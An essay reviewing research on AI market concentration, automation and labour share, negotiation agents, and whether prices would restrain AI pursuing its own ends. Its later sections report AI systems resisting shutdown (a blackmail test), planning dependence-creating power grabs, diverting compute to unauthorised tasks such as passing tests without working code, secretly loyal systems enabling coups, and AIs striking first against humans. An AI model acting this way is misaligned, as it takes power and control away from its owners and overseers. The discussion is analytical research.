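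In the small market, two firms that keep undercutting each other drive the price towards one cent, and neither recovers its training cost. One gives up, and the survivor can raise its price. In the large market, each firm sells 500 billion answers and recovers its training cost by adding a fiftieth of a cent to the price of each, so customers pay almost nothing extra to have two suppliers.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) think economies of scale may push AI towards concentration in the long run, but they didn't see this happening yet. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. Users had only a 58% chance of preferring OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked laboratory's, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

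The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, are more worried. They argue that training costs keep newcomers out, and that a popular model collects data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users. They also examine the chips and cloud computing that models depend on. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines for making the smallest ones. Three companies dominate cloud computing, the renting out of computers in large data centres. Some cloud customers said that even a 20% discount wouldn't persuade them to switch, because they would have to rebuild too much of their software.

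### The case that rivals can catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs little relative to the size of the market, as in the second row of the table. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that companies just behind the leaders can copy them at a fraction of the cost. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million after two years. And since doubling a model's performance takes many times more computing, a slightly worse model can be far cheaper. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a better model than GPT-4 for about $5 million, compared with $100 million for GPT-4. They acknowledge that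 the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research. They also say DeepSeek did this a year after GPT-4's release, but it took 21 months.

On user data, they point out that models now improve mainly by practising on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. This is a good answer to the claim that user data makes the best model unbeatable. It's a weaker answer to the worry that users will find it hard to leave, because an assistant's memory of them can keep them from switching even if their data never improves the model.

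### What the model market looked like in late 2026

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, and the further these models lag behind proprietary ones, the weaker the limit. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

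Other measures give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the private figure may be closer to what customers experience. In cybersecurity skills, Barry found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

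Prices also support Goldstein and Salib's view. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. Customers still pay a lot for that lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year by August, although they think the best open models can do many of the same coding tasks. This revenue doesn't prove that Anthropic has market power, because the company also has enormous costs. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from ICLE, a research centre that studies competition law, fairly says that durable market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive".

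So Goldstein and Salib have been right about models so far. But their argument relies on companies continuing to give models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta did so partly because it earned its money from advertising and was too far behind to sell its models. A company that caught up might stop giving them away. A four-month lead could also matter much more if AI made research faster, or in activities such as trading and hacking, where a slight advantage can decide who wins.

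### Chips and cloud computing

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and both markets look much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives its gross margin as 74.8%, which means NVIDIA keeps about three-quarters of what customers pay after covering the cost of making its products, a share that firms facing strong competition rarely keep.

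Cloud computing is more contested. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Google had gained three percentage points in a year and Amazon had lost three, so customers do switch providers, or at least new ones choose differently. But the three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, though the analyst who compiled the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit.

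In the most hopeful part of their essay, Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion. Competition holds each company's profit to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion, so nearly all the benefit goes to everyone else and wealth may become more equal. But each company also spends $9.9 trillion a year. If half of that went on chips at NVIDIA's current margin, chip makers would earn a gross profit of about $3.7 trillion from each AI company, 37 times that company's own profit. Goldstein and Salib accept that a supplier with market power could capture the gains. They don't say how likely this is, though it could decide whether their scenario reduces or increases inequality.

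NVIDIA's profit margin may not last, because Google, Amazon and others are making their own chips. That would help spread wealth and power, although the new competitors are mostly the companies that already own the data centres. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing power.

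### Remedies for monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before concentration sets in, because lawsuits take years and deal with one abuse at a time. They borrow most of their remedies from the law on railways and other utilities. A government could require cloud companies to make their systems compatible, forbid them to favour their own products, or stop one company from owning several layers of the industry. It could also regulate prices, offer public computing services, or encourage cooperatives that share profits with their users.

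Goldstein and Salib think regulating the prices of AI models would be disastrous. They argue that because even experts disagree about which research will succeed, society needs many companies making expensive bets, and companies won't make those bets without a chance of large profits. They cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that innovation is fastest when firms have some market power but not too much. They doubt that a public AI company could compete with private ones for engineers, though they would support one with a specific goal that the market neglects. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would do "nothing, at least for now".

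The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Goldstein and Salib object mainly to price controls on models. They favour competition, and a rule that made it easy to switch cloud companies would increase it. The evidence of concentration is also stronger for cloud companies than for models.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that the journalists, researchers and artists whose work AI companies train on form groups to negotiate payment and terms of use together. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the computers to exploit it. Governments would have to promise not to treat the bargaining groups as illegal cartels. If Goldstein and Salib are right that models now learn mostly from practice, the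 groups will have less bargaining power than they would have had in 2023, although AI will still need fresh news and research.

### How automation moves income to owners

Wages can rise while the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, falls. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $60. AI then triples output to $300, and the labour share drops from 60% to 30%. Nearly everyone is richer, but the society is far less equal, because workers' income rises by half, to $90, while owners' income rises from $40 to $210.

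How wages change depends mostly on what AI still can't do. If an audit takes an accountant ten hours and AI learns to do nine of them for almost nothing, one accountant can finish ten audits in the time one used to take. Each accountant's hour then becomes more valuable if clients want many more audits at the lower price; otherwise, many accountants have to find other work. Once AI can do the tenth hour for a dollar, few clients will pay a person more than that for it.

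Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh turned this reasoning into a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that AI automates progressively harder ones. Wages can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain for people, but they collapse if AI eventually masters everything people can do. Wages can also fall before that point, when AI takes over tasks faster than the economy builds new machines and premises for the displaced workers to use. Nobody knows whether human abilities have a limit that AI can reach, so nobody knows which case is realistic.

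Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel take the pessimistic case further in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, wealth inequality partly corrected itself. More machines were of little use without more people to run them, so returns on capital fell as it accumulated, and wages rose. If AI and robots can run the machines, that correction stops. The rich also save a larger share of their income. Suppose two families live off investments that return 10% a year. One has $100 million and spends a tenth of its return, while the other has $1 million and spends half. After 30 years, the first has about $1.3 billion and the second about $4.3 million, so the richer family has gone from having 100 times as much as the other to about 300 times as much. Trammell and Patel think only heavy taxes on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this.

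The writer Ben Thompson replied in January 2026 that people will still pay for things because other people made them. This is plausible for concerts, restaurants and childcare, but if mainly the owners of capital have the money to pay for them, many people would depend on a few rich customers. Other critics point to past data, which mostly suggest that machines can't easily replace workers. But those machines needed people to operate them, so the data are weak evidence about AI that doesn't. A better objection is that great fortunes often shrink, as heirs spend them and new companies displace old ones. Trammell and Patel's arithmetic assumes that AI wouldn't speed up that turnover.

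### What the labour data show so far

In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of American national income. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the *International Business Times* (December 2026). This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is partly why it is lower than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

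AI can explain only a small part of that fall. The same measure fell from about 57% around 2000 to about 53% by the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT was released. Economists blame cheaper machinery, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people. The AI boom may also lower the measured share without replacing any workers, because national income in this measure includes money that only replaces worn-out equipment, and AI chips lose their value within a few years.

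The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A version of the study from a year earlier had found a gap of 13%. The researchers had payroll records from millions of workers and could compare people within the same firm, so a bad year for technology companies can't easily explain the result. But their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", reports no such effect across the workforce as a whole.

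Results from other countries are weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also declined in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks.

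Earlier research on industrial robots also found varied effects. Marciniak's review cites studies in which robots reduced employment and wages in parts of the United States, while cheaper robots raised employment in Japan because factories expanded. In Germany, factories lost jobs but services gained them, and much of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing. AI may now be having a similar effect, with firms keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. That would be much less harmful if the young people found other good jobs, but we can't tell from the study of exposed occupations whether they do.

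### Better agents and personal prices

People with more money might also buy better AI to bargain for them. In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in 2026, Claude agents haggled over the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals. When Anthropic gave some people its strongest model and others a smaller one, the stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that stronger models usually negotiated better prices in simulated shopping.

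The sums in Project Deal were only a few dollars an item, and the sellers were colleagues. With rents, salaries or insurance claims, the same advantage could cost a family thousands. Cheap models will keep improving, but the result of a negotiation depends on how good your agent is compared with the other side's. A tenant whose free assistant is as good as last year's best one may still lose to a landlord with this year's best. One partial defence is to post fixed prices, as most shops do, so that nobody has to haggle.

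Sellers can also use AI to estimate what each customer would pay and set prices accordingly. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) tested this with ZipRecruiter, a site where companies advertise jobs. Personalized prices raised its expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group lost, although more than 60% of them paid less. If willingness to pay mostly reflects wealth, such prices could reduce inequality. But they could also increase it by charging more to people who are desperate or don't know how to shop around.

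Shoppers tend to object to such pricing when they learn about it. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative had 437 people check grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same time, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and hadn't used personal data. It stopped varying them within weeks of the report. Outside groups had compared prices for these customers, but an individual talking to an AI seller wouldn't have that help.

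### Evidence that AI helps people catch up

Several good experiments suggest that AI helps weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, the workers solved 15% more problems per hour. Beginners gained the most, while the best workers got slightly faster and slightly less accurate. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) found that giving professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

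AI doesn't always narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor. The stronger businesses improved by about 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse, possibly because their owners asked about harder problems. Even where AI does narrow the gap between workers, the gap between workers and owners can still widen. If beginners with AI can do an expert's job, an employer may hire more beginners, but may also pay everybody less, or buy the AI and hire nobody.

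Wide access to AI is the best evidence that AI markets spread benefits rather than concentrate them. More than a billion people use AI assistants, many without paying, and get help with law, medicine and schoolwork that once only the well-off could afford. Income statistics mostly leave out this benefit. It makes life more equal in an important way, even if shareholders get much richer. But access doesn't give users any say over the companies that provide it, so it does more for equality of condition than for equality of standing.

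### From wealth to political power

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rich companies influence policy well beyond their own industry, such as tax and labour law. They cite research in which majority opinion has essentially no effect when wealthy people disagree with it. The best-known such study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), covered 1,779 policy questions. J. Alexander Branham and colleagues later pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. So wealth does bring political influence, but probably much less than Narechania and Sitaraman suggest.

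AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Competition between AI companies can therefore give voters a choice of well-funded arguments. But the companies won't spend much to support policies they all dislike, such as a heavy tax on their profits.

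A government can also come to depend on a company. Marciniak thinks private power is most dangerous when a service is important, hard to replace and secretive, and people cannot effectively appeal the provider's decisions. In 2022, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Ukraine had no other supplier. But states still have strong powers over companies. When Anthropic sought limits on military uses of Claude in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

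The greatest danger is that a few people could rule without anyone else's cooperation. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI could do all intellectual work, concentration in the industry would give its owners unprecedented power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a head of state or company could staff an army, a police force or a laboratory with AI systems that obey only that leader, or secretly build the same loyalty into systems that other people use. The leader would no longer need the people who might have resisted, which is also the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

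This would require AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do, which it can't yet. It would also require a large lead, because rivals with equally good AI could resist. The leading models are only a few months ahead of the open-weight ones, which is a real protection as long as rivals have enough chips to run the open-weight models. That protection would disappear if progress became so fast that a few months' lead was decisive. A president could do the same with government-owned AI, so the danger isn't specific to companies.

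### Numbers to watch

Chip makers' margins may be the most informative figure about the industry. If NVIDIA's margin falls well below 75% while spending on AI keeps growing, competition is reaching chip making, the layer that Goldstein and Salib left out. If the margin stays near 75% and open models fall more than a year behind closed ones on private tests, Narechania and Sitaraman's worries would look much more justified.

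To track how AI affects workers, researchers should measure the labour share industry by industry, after subtracting the cost of worn-out equipment. If the share falls fastest where firms use AI most, AI is probably responsible. Researchers should also follow the young Americans who didn't get jobs in exposed occupations. If they earn as much as slightly older workers did at the same age, other jobs have made up for the ones they didn't get.

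Anthropic or an independent group could repeat Project Deal every year with free and paid assistants from several companies, to see whether the difference in the prices they negotiate grows. Researchers could also apply Gilens and Page's approach to AI policy by listing the proposals on which AI companies and most voters disagree, then counting how often each side wins. A single defeat for voters would mean little, but if they lost more often as the companies grew richer, that would be strong evidence that AI wealth was turning into political power.

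## Whether prices would restrain AI that pursues its own ends

So far, the profit an AI makes has belonged to a person or a company. But an AI agent might pursue aims that its owner never intended. Prices restrain people because people want money and usually have to please others to get it. Prices could restrain such an AI in the same way, but only while it needs something that people supply.

### Why an AI might seek power

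Power-seeking means acquiring money, resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers to search for proofs. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off.

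Critics reply that the risk depends on the goals AI systems will actually have, which developers can influence. This reply is weaker for an AI rewarded for profit, because making money is its goal from the start, and control over customers, suppliers or regulators would often bring in more of it. Training can also turn a means into an end. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. An AI trained to make money might likewise keep accumulating money or influence when this no longer helped its owner.

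### Why it might not

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks no known case of AI misbehaviour comes close to that.

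Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can act differently as an agent than its answers in conversation suggest.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, staying switched on is best at least as often as shutting down. An agent that stays on can still reach many states, while one that shuts down is left with only one. Thorstad replaces that one state with a large network of harmless ones, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep. If they would do so,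 the danger is easy to fix, and if they wouldn't, the number of options an agent has is a poor guide to what it will do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more power under some versions of this definition. But often neither of two options clearly gives more power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few excellent ones.

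Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts an AI's behaviour best when near-absolute power is within its reach. It predicts much less in a world with many powers, where trying to gain more power is risky. This helps the case for markets, since an AI would have less reason to seek power in an economy with many strong rivals. It also makes the concentration of chips and data centres more worrying.

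Models have shown some of this behaviour in tests. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers had designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting, so the result doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. On Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it, but it had been told to make money. The evidence shows that models sometimes seek power when it would serve a goal, but not that they seek it regardless of their goal.

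### An agent with two aims

Collina and colleagues studied how competition affects what AI models tell their users. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies how prices affect what AI agents do with a company's computers. Each firm in the model hands its computing capacity to an agent, which chooses how much to divert to a task the owner didn't authorise. The agent makes the following sum as large as possible:

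m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

- A is the firm's computing capacity.
- b is the part the agent diverts, so A − b is left for useful work.
- Π is the profit from that useful work, after the owner has hired workers at the going wage.
- X is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms.
- m(X) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits everyone.
- f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to it.

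The unauthorised task might be to pass a software test without making the software work. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the agent's score leaves out something the owner cares about. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

An agent with its own aims might still care about profit because, as Pinter suggests, the firm's revenue may pay for the agent's computing power. So an AI's need for money can make it dangerous but can also let prices influence its behavior. Arbel and colleagues rely on the same need when they argue that fines could restrain companies run by AI.

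### How falling wages restrain the agent

When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so they want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of people looking for work stays the same, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a stronger reason to return capacity to useful work.

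In an illustration that uses example values from Pinter's paper, output falls by 13% if agents divert half of all capacity. One more unit of useful work then adds 74% more to profit than it did when agents diverted nothing. Scarcity alone would raise this added profit by 59%, and lower wages account for the rest.

Prices therefore restrain the agents partly by cutting the pay of workers, who did nothing wrong. Wages and owners' income both fall by 13%, as output does, so the ratio of owners' income to wages stays the same.

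### How the economy can tip

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter cites a July 2026 incident in which unauthorised actions by AI agents at OpenAI affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the economic model, the probability of a common loss is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how quickly the danger grows with it. If the loss happens, everyone keeps only a fraction ρ of their income, so the expected fraction kept is m = 1 − q + ρq.

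A common loss would reduce profit but not the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. For example, an agent that passes a test today keeps its score even if the firm's income collapses later. So when agents expect a loss, useful work becomes less attractive and they divert more to unauthorised tasks, which makes the loss more likely. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the rewards from both kinds of work equally.

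The next table continues the illustration with values that Pinter chose to show how an economy can have two stable outcomes. They include a 99% loss of income.

| Diversion that agents expect | Share of profit that firms expect to keep | Diversion that agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 61% | 8% |
| 20% | 37% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 88% |

Agents who expect 20% diversion choose 17%. If they then expect 17%, they choose less again, and diversion settles at about 3%. Agents who expect 50% choose 56%, and diversion climbs to about 87%. The tipping point between these two outcomes is an expected diversion of about 35%.

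The agents have the same aims in both stable outcomes, but the chance of a common loss is about 14% in one and 99% in the other. Even before any loss, wages are a third lower in the bad outcome. Making the agents care a little less about the unauthorised task might not prevent the bad outcome, because Pinter shows that for some weights that agents place on that task, an economy could have either no diversion or a great deal.

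### Why more checking may not help

Owners could pay for hidden tests that make it harder for an AI agent to get credit for bad work. Each owner expects to gain from this at the current wage. But if every owner does it, firms produce more and compete for workers, which raises wages. Useful AI work then earns less than the owners expected, and agents return to some of their diversion.

Because of this, owners in Pinter's one-sector model would spend slightly too much on checking if there were no common risk. More checking also makes a common loss less likely, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

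Firms in this model also tend to install too much AI, because each ignores the risk its own agent adds for everyone else. In one of Pinter's examples, the best amount is 14% less than firms choose. When the economy has two sectors, firms can instead install too little, since more AI in one sector can make useful work in the other more valuable. Pinter measures welfare by households' total consumption, so the model leaves out how evenly people share it and how much say they have.

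### Where the estimates came from

Lacking data on how much capacity real agents divert, Pinter asked four language models (from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) three times each for plausible values for 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year.

The central estimates implied a single outcome, with no bad alternative. In that outcome, agents diverted between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from the common risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

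This is weak evidence that prices keep AI under control. Diversion was low mainly because the language models' assumptions made it low even without common risk. In two of the models' 36 less typical scenarios, the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found that a combination of values within one model's suggested ranges allows a bad outcome alongside a good one.

Agents in the model also have few ways to seek power. An agent can't use what it diverts to buy more computers or find another source of income. If it could pay for its own computing power, the firm's profit might no longer matter to it. Without the profit term in its objective, an agent diverts everything, however far wages fall.

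Wages matter in the model because production needs workers. Pinter also examined the effect of AI taking over more of their tasks while firms keep the same computing capacity. In one example, the share of tasks that need people fell from 65% to 55%. Useful AI work became more valuable, so diversion fell from 11% to 7% of capacity. Output rose by 5%, but wages fell by 11%. An agent can therefore serve its owner better while workers earn less.

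### Whether trade would keep the peace

Pinter's agents own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. (They also wrote the essay arguing that AI isn't a natural monopoly.)

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would have a reason to resist, and people would then have a reason to act before it could. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

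Threatening the AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. People also couldn't credibly promise not to shut it down as AI became more capable. A peace treaty would be equally hard to enforce, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal benefits both sides, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of all later deals.

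In an invented example, peace without trade is worth 10 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 12 and leaves the opponent with 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose trade then gives each side an extra 1 a year during peace, and both discount the future at 5% a year. If trade can continue forever, it is worth 20, which makes peace worth 30, more than the 12 from attacking a peaceful opponent.

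Trade makes peace possible here but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack would do better to attack too, because it would get 2 instead of 0. If AIs will need people for only two more years, the remaining trade is worth less than 2, and attacking is again the better choice. If both sides can foresee that date, each has a reason to strike first, so peace could end much earlier.

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks even a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about people might limit what it takes from them. The worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee to a rival AI, and it cares little about the future. A patient AI with no rivals would take only part of what people make, because taking everything would leave less to take later. People could also refuse to produce more than they need to survive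 unless the AI paid them in advance.

Thompson acknowledges that such an AI would rule as a far-sighted autocrat. People would survive, perhaps comfortably, but they would lose collective self-determination and equal standing. The argument also depends on the AI wanting what people produce.

### How long AIs will need people

Salib and Goldstein think mutually beneficial deals may be possible "for much longer than many expect". People may stay better than AI at some valuable tasks. Even if they don't, AIs might hire them because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything if your own time is valuable enough.

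Suppose an AI can keep ten sets of accounts in an hour and a person can keep one. If the AI could earn $1,000 by spending that hour on research, each set of accounts costs it $100 in lost earnings, so it would gain by hiring a person for less than $100 an hour. But if it can run a copy of itself on computing power rented for $5 an hour, each set costs 50 cents. Nobody would then pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to do the accounts. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while computing power is scarce.

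*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a bargain over resources between people and AI. It tests whether the bargain leaves people at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a higher standard than peace. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most what it would lose without their help. If their help accounts for 30% of its output, it will give up at most 30% of the resources.

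Whether that is enough depends on how productive AI makes those resources. If it makes them five times as productive, people can live as well as before on a fifth of them. A deal can then benefit both sides if people contribute 30% of the AI's output, but not if they contribute 10%. Growth therefore helps people, but they lose out if AI becomes independent of them faster than it makes their share more productive.

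Competition among AIs can raise people's share up to the full value of their help, but no higher. It raises the price of what people supply but doesn't create demand for it.

People also compete with one another, so if an AI can get the same work from several similar groups, those groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something scarce, such as the supply of chips, could keep its bargaining power long after most people had lost theirs. Average human income could then stay high while equality of condition and standing collapsed.

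An AI that no longer needs people might also have no reason to harm them, which is reassuring if its goals are limited. But an AI with open-ended goals could leave people worse off without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy. People could still protect themselves if they could penalize it heavily enough, for example through courts, but that would again depend on who enforced the rulings.

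The two sides disagree mainly about when AIs will stop needing anything from people, and less about what happens after that. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might have nothing to gain from trade, and concentrate on the period before AIs reach that point. That period could last a long time if new tasks for people keep appearing, or if robots remain poor at building and repairing the factories, power stations and data centres that AI depends on, but it could be short if robots learn to do that work.

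Property rights could shorten the period in which an AI needs people. An AI that earned money by trading with people could spend it on robots and chip factories that made those people unnecessary. The law could forbid such purchases, but that would reduce the gains from trade that were supposed to make peace worthwhile.

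## Whether governments and company rules would protect these values better

The boldest alternative to markets in the twentieth century was an economy planned by the state, and it did much worse by self-determination.

### What planned economies did

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it still joined arms races, polluted and covered up accidents. It signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. To irrigate cotton, planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, which shrank to about a tenth of its former size. Soviet managers worked to meet output targets, which, like profit, are proxies.

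Soviet incomes were more equal than those in most market economies, but people were unequal in standing. Party officials had their own shops and hospitals and could ruin anyone who criticised them. In East Germany, a country of 16 million people, the secret police had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and roughly twice as many informants.

States also compete in arms whatever their economic system. The United States and the Soviet Union each built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. Today China's government sets priorities for AI and directs some of the investment, largely for security and national strength. Military leaders would still worry about falling behind other countries even if every private AI company closed.

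However, markets probably make powerful AI arrive sooner. A company's owners can get rich if a data centre pays off, so they have a stronger incentive to build one than an official does. Even in China, companies such as DeepSeek build the leading models. Faster progress gives people less time to adapt their laws, so although markets didn't create this danger, they may make it worse.

The Soviet record is also better evidence about dictatorship than about public ownership. Norway owns most of its largest oil company and remains a democracy. Governments can end a race by treaty. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, for example, and has about 12,000 now. AI companies that agreed to slow down together, by contrast, might be breaking competition law.

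### Whether growth is the problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy whose goal is endless growth isn't aligned with human wellbeing, so the AI that companies develop in it is unlikely to be aligned with it either. Companies race because the economy rewards speed and profit more than safety. More efficient AI may not reduce the damage to the environment, because companies tend to use the savings to produce more.

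They draw on post-growth economics, the view that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and focus on meeting everyone's needs within environmental limits. Its main idea for AI is satisficing, which means reaching several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme.

The earlier example of an assistant with 100 units of effort shows why minimum standards might work. Suppose the assistant had to spend at least 25 units each on speed, charm and support for the user's independent judgement. The user's welfare would be at least 17.1, close to the best possible 17.3, no matter how the assistant spent the other 25. But minimum standards protect only the values someone has included. O'Neill and colleagues would use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a set of social minimums and environmental limits. The social minimums include equality and political voice,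 so the Doughnut covers more of these values than profit does.

They also suggest turning the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, nationalising AI development, or moving it to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would tax wealth and cap data centres' energy use. To protect people's autonomy, they prefer specialised tools that people control over agents that make decisions for them.

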